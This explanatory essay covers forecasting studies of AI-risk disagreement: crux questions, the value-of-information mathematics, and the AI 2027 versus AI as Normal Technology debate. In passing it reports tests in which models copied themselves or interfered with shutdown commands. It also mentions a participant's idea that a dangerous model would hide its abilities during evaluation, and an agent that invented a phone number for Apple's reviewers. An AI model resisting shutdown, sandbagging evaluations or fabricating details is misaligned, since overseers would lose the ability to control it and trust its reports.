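Every two weeks the institute turned about 11 of the most promising ideas into forecasting questions. It also considered ideas from a separate project on conditional trees, which are branching sets of conditional forecasts. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more.

For each crux question, a participant gave the probability of a catastrophe, the probability that the question would resolve yes, and the probability of a catastrophe if it did. These three numbers determine the probability of a catastrophe if the question resolves no. The institute then calculated how useful the answer would be to that person and to a pair of people who disagreed.

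The question that did best at bringing people together concerned METR, then called ARC Evals, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. These are the forecasts of a skeptic and a concerned participant under the aliases Blake and Yael:

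| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Both metrics use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. For probabilities p and q of the same event, it is:

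KL(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

It measures how much a forecaster should expect to gain under a logarithmic scoring rule by switching from q to p, if p is correct. The institute's figures use base-10 logarithms.

**Value of information** is the amount a person expects to gain by learning the answer to the crux:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

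For Yael, the value of the METR question is 0.315 × KL(0.305, 0.229) + 0.685 × KL(0.194, 0.229), or about 0.0032. That is 1.35% of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which is about 0.234.

**Value of discrimination** is the amount by which two people should expect their disagreement to shrink. Let D be the KL divergence between their forecasts, calculated in both directions and added together. Let q be a compromise between their probabilities for the crux, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Then:

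VOD = D now − [q × D if yes + (1 − q) × D if no]

For Blake and Yael, q is about 22%. Their disagreement, D, is 0.493 now. It would rise to 0.696 if the answer were yes and fall to 0.401 if it were no. The VOD is therefore 0.493 − (0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401), or about 0.026, which is a little over 5% of their present disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues applied that percentage to the 22.7-point gap and reported that the question would close about 1.2 points. This mixes two scales, because the percentage describes KL divergence, not percentage points. Weighting the gaps in points directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point, which doesn't change the conclusion.

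A question can also have negative VOD, meaning its answer is expected to push people further apart. The question with the lowest VOD was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend) would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. Concerned participants would find a yes very reassuring and a no slightly worrying. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their forecasts at all. Both groups expected a no, so concerned participants would probably move a little further from the skeptics.

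### Why the best crux closes so little

Yael's own numbers imply that Yael's forecast will not change on average: 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9. The same holds for anyone with consistent forecasts, because someone who expects to lower a probability later should lower it now. The expected narrowing comes from Blake's lower probability of a yes. If Blake is right about that, Yael will probably see a no and drop to 19.4%, while Blake's forecast will hardly change.

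A crux can close a large gap between two sides' forecasts only if they disagree strongly about whether it will happen and agree about what it would mean. Suppose both sides would give a catastrophe a 50% chance if the crux happens and 0% if it doesn't. For their forecasts of the catastrophe to differ by 20 points, their forecasts of the crux must differ by 40.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that when people disagree a lot, there is probably no single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, because "if such a question existed, they would already disagree less." This is a good rule of thumb but not a proof. In one of their own invented examples, Alice gives extinction a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. Learning whether that growth happened would remove almost all of their disagreement,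 which comes from Alice giving the growth a 1% chance and Bob giving it 44%. People who differ that much about the next few years have an obvious question to investigate together, and doing so should narrow their disagreement about both growth and extinction before 2030.

The actual participants had no such topic. Some popular subjects of debate had no value of information for the median person in either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030, and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public file of the participants' forecasts, a skeptic called Eve, for example, gave a 3% chance of catastrophe and a 15% chance that AI would meet certain criteria for playing a large part in cyberattacks. If AI did meet them, Eve would still put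 the chance of catastrophe at 3%.

The skeptics' low starting point also limits how likely the answer to any question is to raise their forecasts substantially. A person who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that forecast to 1%. The median skeptic would raise their forecast to about 1% if METR found the dangerous abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that finding.

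Participants disagreed about how likely explosive economic growth was and about what it would mean for the risk of a catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect.

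A concerned participant called Vincent would put the chance of a catastrophe after such growth at 60%, reasoning that economically useful AI and dangerous AI have a lot in common. Another, Stella, would put it at 1%. Stella had noticed that the resolution criteria excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. The exclusion was written to settle how to count output, but it also made a yes evidence that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

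Other questions might do better than these. The institute found that chance could account for much of the ranking, because each group had only 11 people. For each person's single best question, the median value was 5.3% of that of a crystal ball among the concerned and 9.5% among skeptics. Those figures are probably too high, because the largest of many rough estimates tends to be an overestimate.

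### The wording of the dangerous-capability question

Participants imagined quite different events leading to a yes on the METR question, even though it looks simple. The question is about models avoiding deactivation "in the wild", but the detailed criteria also accept tests that closely simulate real-world conditions. Under those criteria, the evaluators decide what counts as effective.

Several skeptics thought this made it too easy for the question to resolve yes. Ash expected that the conditions might be met "in an underwhelming way". Blake objected that evaluators could pressure a model into suspicious behavior under artificial conditions. Blake would have given a far lower probability to a model doing these things unprompted in the real world. Eve thought safety organizations had strong incentives to announce that the threshold had been crossed.

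Some concerned participants thought it would be hard for the question to resolve yes. Zoe pointed out that a model running copies of itself on rented cloud computers would leave logs that people could trace. Ume doubted that anyone would run such a test in a sufficiently open environment. One reader of the study asked whether avoiding shutdown meant that surviving copies could restart the others, or that a model could break into secure computing clusters, which would be much harder.

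These readings affect the conditional forecasts as much as the probability of a yes. Gus, a skeptic, would go from 0.5% to 5% if METR found the abilities, because that would suggest people were building systems they could hardly control. Five concerned participants would raise their forecasts by 5 to 20 points. But Ume would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system clever enough to pass would probably hide its abilities, so a system that showed them would most likely be safe.

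Alex Lawsen, who commented on the study, suggested that, more generally, people who think AI is dangerous will imagine alarming ways for a question to resolve yes, while people who think it is safe will imagine ways that barely satisfy the rules. The two groups may then give very different conditional forecasts even if they would react the same way to any particular event. Some of the disagreement about what a crux would mean therefore comes from imagining different events under the same criteria. More precise wording can reduce this, but no one can describe in advance every way a question could resolve yes.

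The forecasts also varied with the time allowed and the wording. The median concerned participant gave the METR question 40% in the ten-minute version and 25% in the slightly reworded one-hour version. Another question was whether AI would cause two disasters, the second much larger than the first. If such disasters happened, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version. In the one-hour version, one concerned participant said 90% and another said 6%.

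Since 2024, researchers have published tests of some of the abilities in the METR question. In some tests, a model copied itself to another machine when told to, and in others, a model interfered with a shutdown command in a simulated task. Each test covers only one ability, while a yes requires all three in realistic conditions. Kim, a skeptic whose forecast would rise from 0.02% to 5% after a convincing yes, said the change would depend on how far the result was "real" rather than a model merely passing some researchers' toy threshold. By that standard, tests of separate abilities should change Kim's forecast only slightly.

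### Agreement about harm, disagreement about when

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period. The answers did more than any of the cruxes to change the understanding of what the two groups disagreed about.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
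| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm from AI at some point in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, in the judgment of a panel of economists. "Severe harm" meant extinction, the loss of more than half the population, or a fall in the typical country's life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. (Medians do not have to add up, which is why the skeptics' three periods sum to almost 40% while their figure for the whole millennium is 30%.)

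The skeptics were as sure as the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive this century, and they did not consider it basically harmless. One skeptic thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. For that person, the disagreement about probabilities was not a crux for government policy.

The original dispute was more than a misunderstanding, even though the groups' totals of 30% and 40% were similar. The skeptics placed most of their probability after 2100, while the concerned group placed nearly all of theirs before it. The groups also seem to have feared different things. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's medians for the three routes to extinction add up to 15.5%, and the skeptics' add up to 0.06%. Most of the skeptics' 7.6% came from futures in which people survive but live badly, for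 example under a surveillance state that uses AI. The groups looked more alike than they were because the totals counted both extinction and misery.

Broadening the harm while keeping the 2100 deadline narrows the gap between the groups as a ratio but widens it in percentage points. Their final forecasts of an existential catastrophe, 0.12% and 20%, differ by a factor of about 170, or 20 points. Their forecasts of severe harm, 7.6% and 35%, differ by a factor of less than five, or 27 points. The groups were still 31 points apart when the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of people, so they did not disagree mainly about whether a few survivors would remain.

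The institute's long-run questions therefore resolved little of the disagreement but clarified what most of it was about. Participants who had seemed to disagree about whether AI would become dangerous disagreed mainly about how soon it would, and whether the danger was extinction or something less final. Evidence about how quickly powerful AI could escape human control is therefore relevant to the dispute, but evidence that powerful AI is coming is not.

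The 405-year gap between 2045 and 2450 shows most clearly where the two sides still disagreed. The institute asked when AI's power over people would match or exceed the power people held over other species in 2023. Three skeptics answered "never". In their written reasons and in follow-up calls, skeptics explained how powerful AI could exist for centuries without taking over. They said the last 5% of tasks might include the most important ones, as with self-driving cars that handle everything except the hard cases. AI might also need physical abilities that take much longer to develop than cognitive ones, or people might decide not to deploy it widely.

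Concerned participants expected the step from powerful AI to a dangerous superintelligence to be much shorter than the other group did, partly because AI could speed up its own development. The two groups had agreed on a definition of powerful AI but not on what a system that met it would be like, so their agreement was partly verbal and hid one of their main disagreements.

### Different starting points

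The disagreement about dates may in turn depend on how people think about unfamiliar events. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many less intelligent species.

Teshi, a concerned participant, described this as a difference in which outcome people treat as the default. Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to go extinct and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. With four independent steps at 50% each, the skeptic's method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the concerned person's gives a 6% chance of survival. Both calculations are valid, so the estimate depends mostly on which list a person uses, and no forecast about 2030 tests that choice directly.

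The groups also trusted different people's judgment. The most informative question for skeptics was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would give AI extinction at least 5% by 2030. For concerned participants, it was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Each group presumably thought the people it trusted would change their minds only for a good reason.

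Rosenberg and colleagues also reported that the concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps. Some readers doubted that this was a difference in worldview. One said the study would first have to show that concerned people trust such arguments on other subjects, since otherwise they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who expects things to continue as before.

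A third reader accepted that explanation but thought it did not help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records. This is a serious objection, but most evidence of superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within two years, and their record on AI benchmarks has been poor.

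Participants were also unreliable judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because AI had started to get policymakers' attention. CFAR's step of imagining a crux settled each way is meant to catch such mistakes, but these participants made them even after doing much the same exercise.

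The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, emphasize "the limits of adversarial collaboration", whereas the original subtitle referred to its "potential and pitfalls". Peer review makes the account of the project more trustworthy, but the conclusions still depend on 22 people whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly.

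## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: a failed search for near-term disagreement

In July 2025, two years after the skeptics and the concerned group searched for cruxes, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted a workshop for other people with opposed views of AI. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. That November, the two sides published a joint statement of what they agreed on. A year later, several of the statement's forecasts were in doubt, and the two sides had a near-term disagreement.

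### The two positions

Both sides published their views in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The team expects AI systems to take over AI research, so that each generation helps build the next one faster, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the team's reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, puts this loop 2 to 10 years away. The team does not expect a sudden jump, but continuous progress can still be very steep.

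The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sets out the other position. They use "normal" even for technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species that acts on its own. In their account, a new capability changes little until someone builds it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organizations reorganize around it. The last step can take decades. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power, and it took 40 years to work out that electricity let them reorganize the whole factory around the assembly line, as Narayanan recounts in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference keynote.

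After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, some of them took this as support for Narayanan and Kapoor. The two objected in a guide on AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they had renamed after their essay. They predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. This position is consistent, but it makes most news about what AI can do irrelevant to their main claim.

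Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, which the AI 2027 team considers a fault in the AI as Normal Technology framework. When asked about 2027, they say it will be much like 2025. Because the two groups talk about the future so differently, they were unlikely to have many dated predictions to compare.

### What defining "strong AGI" did

Larsen and Kapoor attended the workshop, as did Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini. Carlini brought the wider group together and drafted the statement, which the others revised until it represented their views. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the resulting statement, defines strong AGI as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, handle new situations, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything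 people can do, faster and more cheaply.

Once they had this definition, both sides accepted two claims:

- Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology. When it automates one task, the people who did that task can usually move to another, and whatever AI can't yet do limits the pace of the whole process.
- Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it in the next decade. By definition, it would also be better than people at moving to new tasks.

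AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agree about what today's systems are like, and that a machine that outdid everyone at everything would be a big deal. Someone who heard only "normal" and "superintelligence by 2027" might have thought they disagreed about both. They do disagree about whether anyone will build such systems in the next decade, and they can state that dispute without the word "normal", so by Chalmers's elimination test only part of their disagreement was verbal.

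The definition also made Narayanan and Kapoor's view testable. They concede that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, their framework has either failed or stopped being useful, although they say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't count against them.

The two sides still differed on what "strong AGI" means. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. The AI 2027 team would presumably apply the term to a model that could do any job but had never been used outside the company's data center. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a model could exist, because they think a system would acquire these abilities only through long practice in the world. The definition covers what a system "can" do, and the two sides disagree about how to find that out. The AI 2027 team added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat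 before strong AGI, particularly if AI took a long time to progress from doing most jobs to doing nearly all of them.

### What "probably" left out

The near-term forecasts in the statement were hedged. Everyone thought it "possible" that AI would match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. None of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They all thought strong AGI would "probably" not arrive before 2029.

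Someone who gives an event a 55% chance and someone who gives it 99% can both call it probable, much as Sherman Kent's analysts could all agree on a "serious possibility". The AI 2027 team said it agreed with this forecast "only barely". Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

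These views would fit, to use invented numbers, Kokotajlo giving strong AGI before 2029 a 40% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor giving it 1%. If those numbers are roughly right, the word "probably" concealed a disagreement of about 39 percentage points, which the two sides could have bet on. If strong AGI arrived before 2029, an observer who had trusted them equally should favor Kokotajlo by 40 to 1. If it didn't, the observer should favor Narayanan and Kapoor by less than 2 to 1 (99 to 60).

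The workshop's participants missed this partly because they were looking for strongly held disagreements. Nobody on the AI 2027 side was confident that strong AGI would come before 2029, and Kokotajlo, who came closest to that view, did not attend. Yudkowsky and Christiano had run into much the same difficulty when they looked for a bet on takeoff, because both thought the same near-term outcome was most likely.

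### What they still disagreed about

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of the claimed direction. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as machines have already done with most physical work, but they expect this to take decades and to leave people with plenty to do, including controlling the AI.

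Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone will get strong AGI by scaling up language models in a lab. Their main example is self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much each round of real driving could expand on the last. DeepMind's AlphaZero, by contrast, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If AI needs far more practice than they do, the group argued, it is less data-efficient, and nothing obvious stops it from improving until it needs less practice than a person.

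This answer works well for driving but less well for Narayanan's example of clinical trials, which can require thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. A smarter researcher might choose better drugs to test, but patients would still need time to get better or worse. The AI 2027 team replies that superintelligent AI could help remove such obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

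Recursive self-improvement is a strong crux for only one side. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treated it as central and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it. They explained that they don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI system and the system can't remove them by improving its own design. They granted that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens, so it is a weak crux for them.

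The two sides even interpret current adoption differently. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize the hours. The AI 2027 team replies that Amazon has changed how people shop even though the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it. Anyone forecasting "fast adoption" would first have to specify whether they mean the share of adults who use AI or the share of work hours they use it for.

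Narayanan and Kapoor think the leading AI benchmarks have poor construct validity, so a top score on a set of software problems doesn't mean that AI can replace software engineers. The AI 2027 team agrees there is a gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller. It considers some benchmarks important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. One is RE-Bench, which consists of machine learning research problems.

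Narayanan gave one reason for the gap in his keynote. An agent that is right 70% of the time might handle the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. His team examined agent benchmarks and found none that distinguished the two cases. When the team measured reliability separately, they found that it had risen by only 5 to 10 percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose sharply.

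### 421 forecasters and their benchmark scores

If people with short timelines expected much higher benchmark scores than people with long ones, each year's results would be evidence about who is right. The AI Digest, a group that explains AI developments, ran a survey that partly tests this. Around the start of 2025, it asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes.

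| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
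| OpenAI rates cybersecurity risk "medium" | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk "high" | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates persuasion risk "high" | Medium | 40% chance | Void |
| OpenAI rates model autonomy risk "medium" | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
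| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(Where there are two starting scores, the second includes OpenAI's o3 model.)

Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected this later. The group with longer timelines was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. An observer could therefore learn almost nothing from a year of benchmark results about which group to trust.

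Hardly anyone in the survey seems to have held the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, so this shouldn't be read as a contest between that view and *AI 2027*. Half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, whereas the median for published AI researchers, given the same definition in 2023, was 2047. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031 at one point, which would have put him among the respondents with longer timelines.

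Epoch AI suggests a better reason to doubt that forecasts of scores can separate the camps. A person can have long timelines and still expect high scores, if they think scores are weak evidence of progress toward human-level AI. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects AGI to take decades, differ crucially on this point.

The forecasters did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They overestimated public concern by a factor of three and underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but even if the correct figure of about $6.4 billion had tripled, the high end of what many expected, it would have reached only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, which counts against the view that adoption will be slow. But it was still only about 0.1% of the size of the US economy, so Narayanan and Kapoor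 can reasonably say that most of the adaptation has yet to happen.

The persuasion question relied on OpenAI's own risk rating, so it became void when the company dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025. This was unlucky, because persuasion is one of two areas, along with forecasting events such as elections, in which Narayanan and Kapoor had made a concrete prediction. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Neither prediction had a deadline, which may be why they didn't supply the near-term dispute the workshop was looking for.

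### The shared forecasts in 2026

| What both sides expected | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI may still fail at simple errands at the end of 2029 | Open |
| Before strong AGI, automation speeds up AI research, but not dramatically | Doubtful |
| AI can't independently discover new science by early 2029 | Depends on "independently" and "science" |
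| Strong AGI probably doesn't arrive before 2029 | One side no longer seems to expect this |

The statement was also pessimistic about how soon AI would discover anything by itself. It predicted that the world of early 2029 would look basically like that of 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AIs unable to "independently discover new science". Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Days later, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own the same day. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a grid of numbers. Fairly few additions and multiplications are enough to compute the determinant, and the proofs show that they are not enough for the permanent.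 Since the late 1970s, researchers had regarded the problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the most famous question in computer science.

Whether these results refute the forecast depends first on what "independently" means, and there are at least three candidates:

1. No person contributes ideas to the solution.
2. No person chooses the question.
3. No person has to judge whether the answer is correct or important.

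The Riemann proof doesn't meet the first standard if Alpöge contributed ideas. The VP ≠ VNP proofs may meet it but don't meet the second, because mathematicians posed the problem decades earlier. The third is partly within reach in mathematics, where a program can check a formal proof line by line but can't show why the result matters. Anthropic has a version of the Riemann proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

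"Science" could also exclude mathematics, since a proof requires no experiments. There are fewer clear examples outside mathematics. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) mentions a quantum gravity proposal that a Stanford physicist developed over months with GPT-6 Astra, and a historian who used the same model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. In both cases a person worked with the AI on their own question. The quantum gravity proposal also isn't a discovery yet, because physicists still have to find out whether it is true.

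The forecast therefore stands if AI must choose its own questions, or if only experimental science counts. Both readings are defensible, but the statement specifies neither condition, and most people who read it in November 2025 would probably have taken an AI proof of VP ≠ VNP a year later as a sign that it was wrong. Two months before the proofs, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained about this kind of reinterpretation in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026). He recalls that skeptics once said the time to panic would be when AI solved a famous mathematical problem, and he describes a "neverending shell game" in which people replace each warning sign as soon as it appears.

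Narayanan can partly answer that charge, because he drew his distinction before the November proofs. In July he said that AI was much better at tasks with verifiable results, and he allowed for exceptions to its lack of creativity in narrow areas such as Erdős problems, a large collection of open questions in mathematics. But he also said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great moments in science when someone connects two apparently unrelated fields. If mathematicians find a connection of that kind in the new proofs, he will have been wrong about how close the models were, as well as about the definition of science.

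The word "dramatically" has caused a similar problem for another shared forecast. Both sides had said that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress before strong AGI, though "not dramatically so". The testing organization METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That implies a speedup of about 1.7 times from AI alone (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). Anthropic's own safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" at a doubling or more that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic seems to have crossed it already.

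The shared forecast has probably failed by Anthropic's definition. But the signatories never defined "dramatically", and they might have meant a factor of ten rather than two. The estimate is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

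The Remote Labor Index provides evidence about the gap between benchmarks and useful work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

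This result is harder to dismiss than a high exam score, and it suggests that AI's ability to do paid work can rise as quickly as its test scores. But it doesn't show that AI could replace 41% of freelancers. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, building it, and taking responsibility for the result, and he thinks AI mainly speeds up the building. A freelance project begins after the client has decided what to ask for. The 41.3% score also doesn't show whether a client could tell in advance which projects the agent would get right.

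### The promised metrics

At the end of the joint statement, the two sides said they were working together on metrics to show which of their two futures was on the way, and told readers to stay tuned. No joint set of metrics seems to have appeared. The nearest thing is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced in April 2026 in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. Its 17 members have a range of expectations about AI, but they don't include Kokotajlo, Lifland or Larsen.

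CRUX gives an AI agent one long, messy task in the real world, and people study in detail what it does. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can overstate what AI can do because developers train models to do well on the benchmarks, as Goodhart's law predicts. Scores can also understate it when an agent gets stuck on something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA.

In the first CRUX test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It finished the app and submitted it within 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed help once, because it couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one. A human assistant would be unlikely to do that, and it resembles the joint statement's hypothetical example of an AI that bungles a flight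 booking and then lies about it.

We can learn a lot from the test about what agents could do in early 2026, but we can't use it to tell which future is coming unless the two sides gave its result different probabilities beforehand. Kapoor and colleagues report no such forecasts. Each test also covers only one task, so another attempt might go differently.

CRUX also planned to test the automation of AI research, which is closer to the dispute. In his keynote, Narayanan described an experiment in which agents get a few thousand dollars and a research problem that researchers have solved but not yet published. Those researchers then judge the agents' work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August 2026 essay listed on AI as Normal Technology, reports early evidence from two case studies. The claim in its title is compatible with METR's estimate, since AI could double the pace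 of research by handling experiments and code while people still choose the direction.

### Where the two sides stand now

The AI 2027 team's views had shifted in both directions. At the time of the joint statement, its members' median dates for strong AGI were two to four years later than when they published *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The team's views changed sharply after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November 2026.

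They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. This nearly matches the joint statement's definition of strong AGI, with a deadline one year earlier. Unless they see a large difference between the two definitions, it is hard to see how they could all still say that strong AGI will "probably" not arrive before 2029.

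The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his view. He had said that models were becoming impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predicted. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their views in the same way. On November 10, 2026, the day the AI 2027 team published its new forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They take AI's potential to transform society seriously, but still think the pace of human and organizational change will limit that transformation more than the pace of AI progress will. They plan to gather evidence on self-improvement, adoption and bottlenecks.

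In his keynote, Narayanan also separated four things that people used to discuss together: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of them implies any of the others. Even "self-improvement" can mean a program that tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps those that work, or a system that replaces the creativity of every AI researcher in the world. He thinks companies could achieve some form of self-improvement soon, and that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

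Near-term disagreement would therefore be easier to find today than it was at the July 2025 workshop. Narayanan and Kapoor would surely give a much lower probability to the AI 2027 team's forecast for the end of 2027. But that forecast tests their view of AI's capabilities more than their main thesis, which is about what happens after AI gains those capabilities. A question closer to that thesis is how many office jobs will have disappeared two years after a company can do without human AI researchers. Neither side has published a number for that.

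## Did language models refute early arguments about teaching AI human values?

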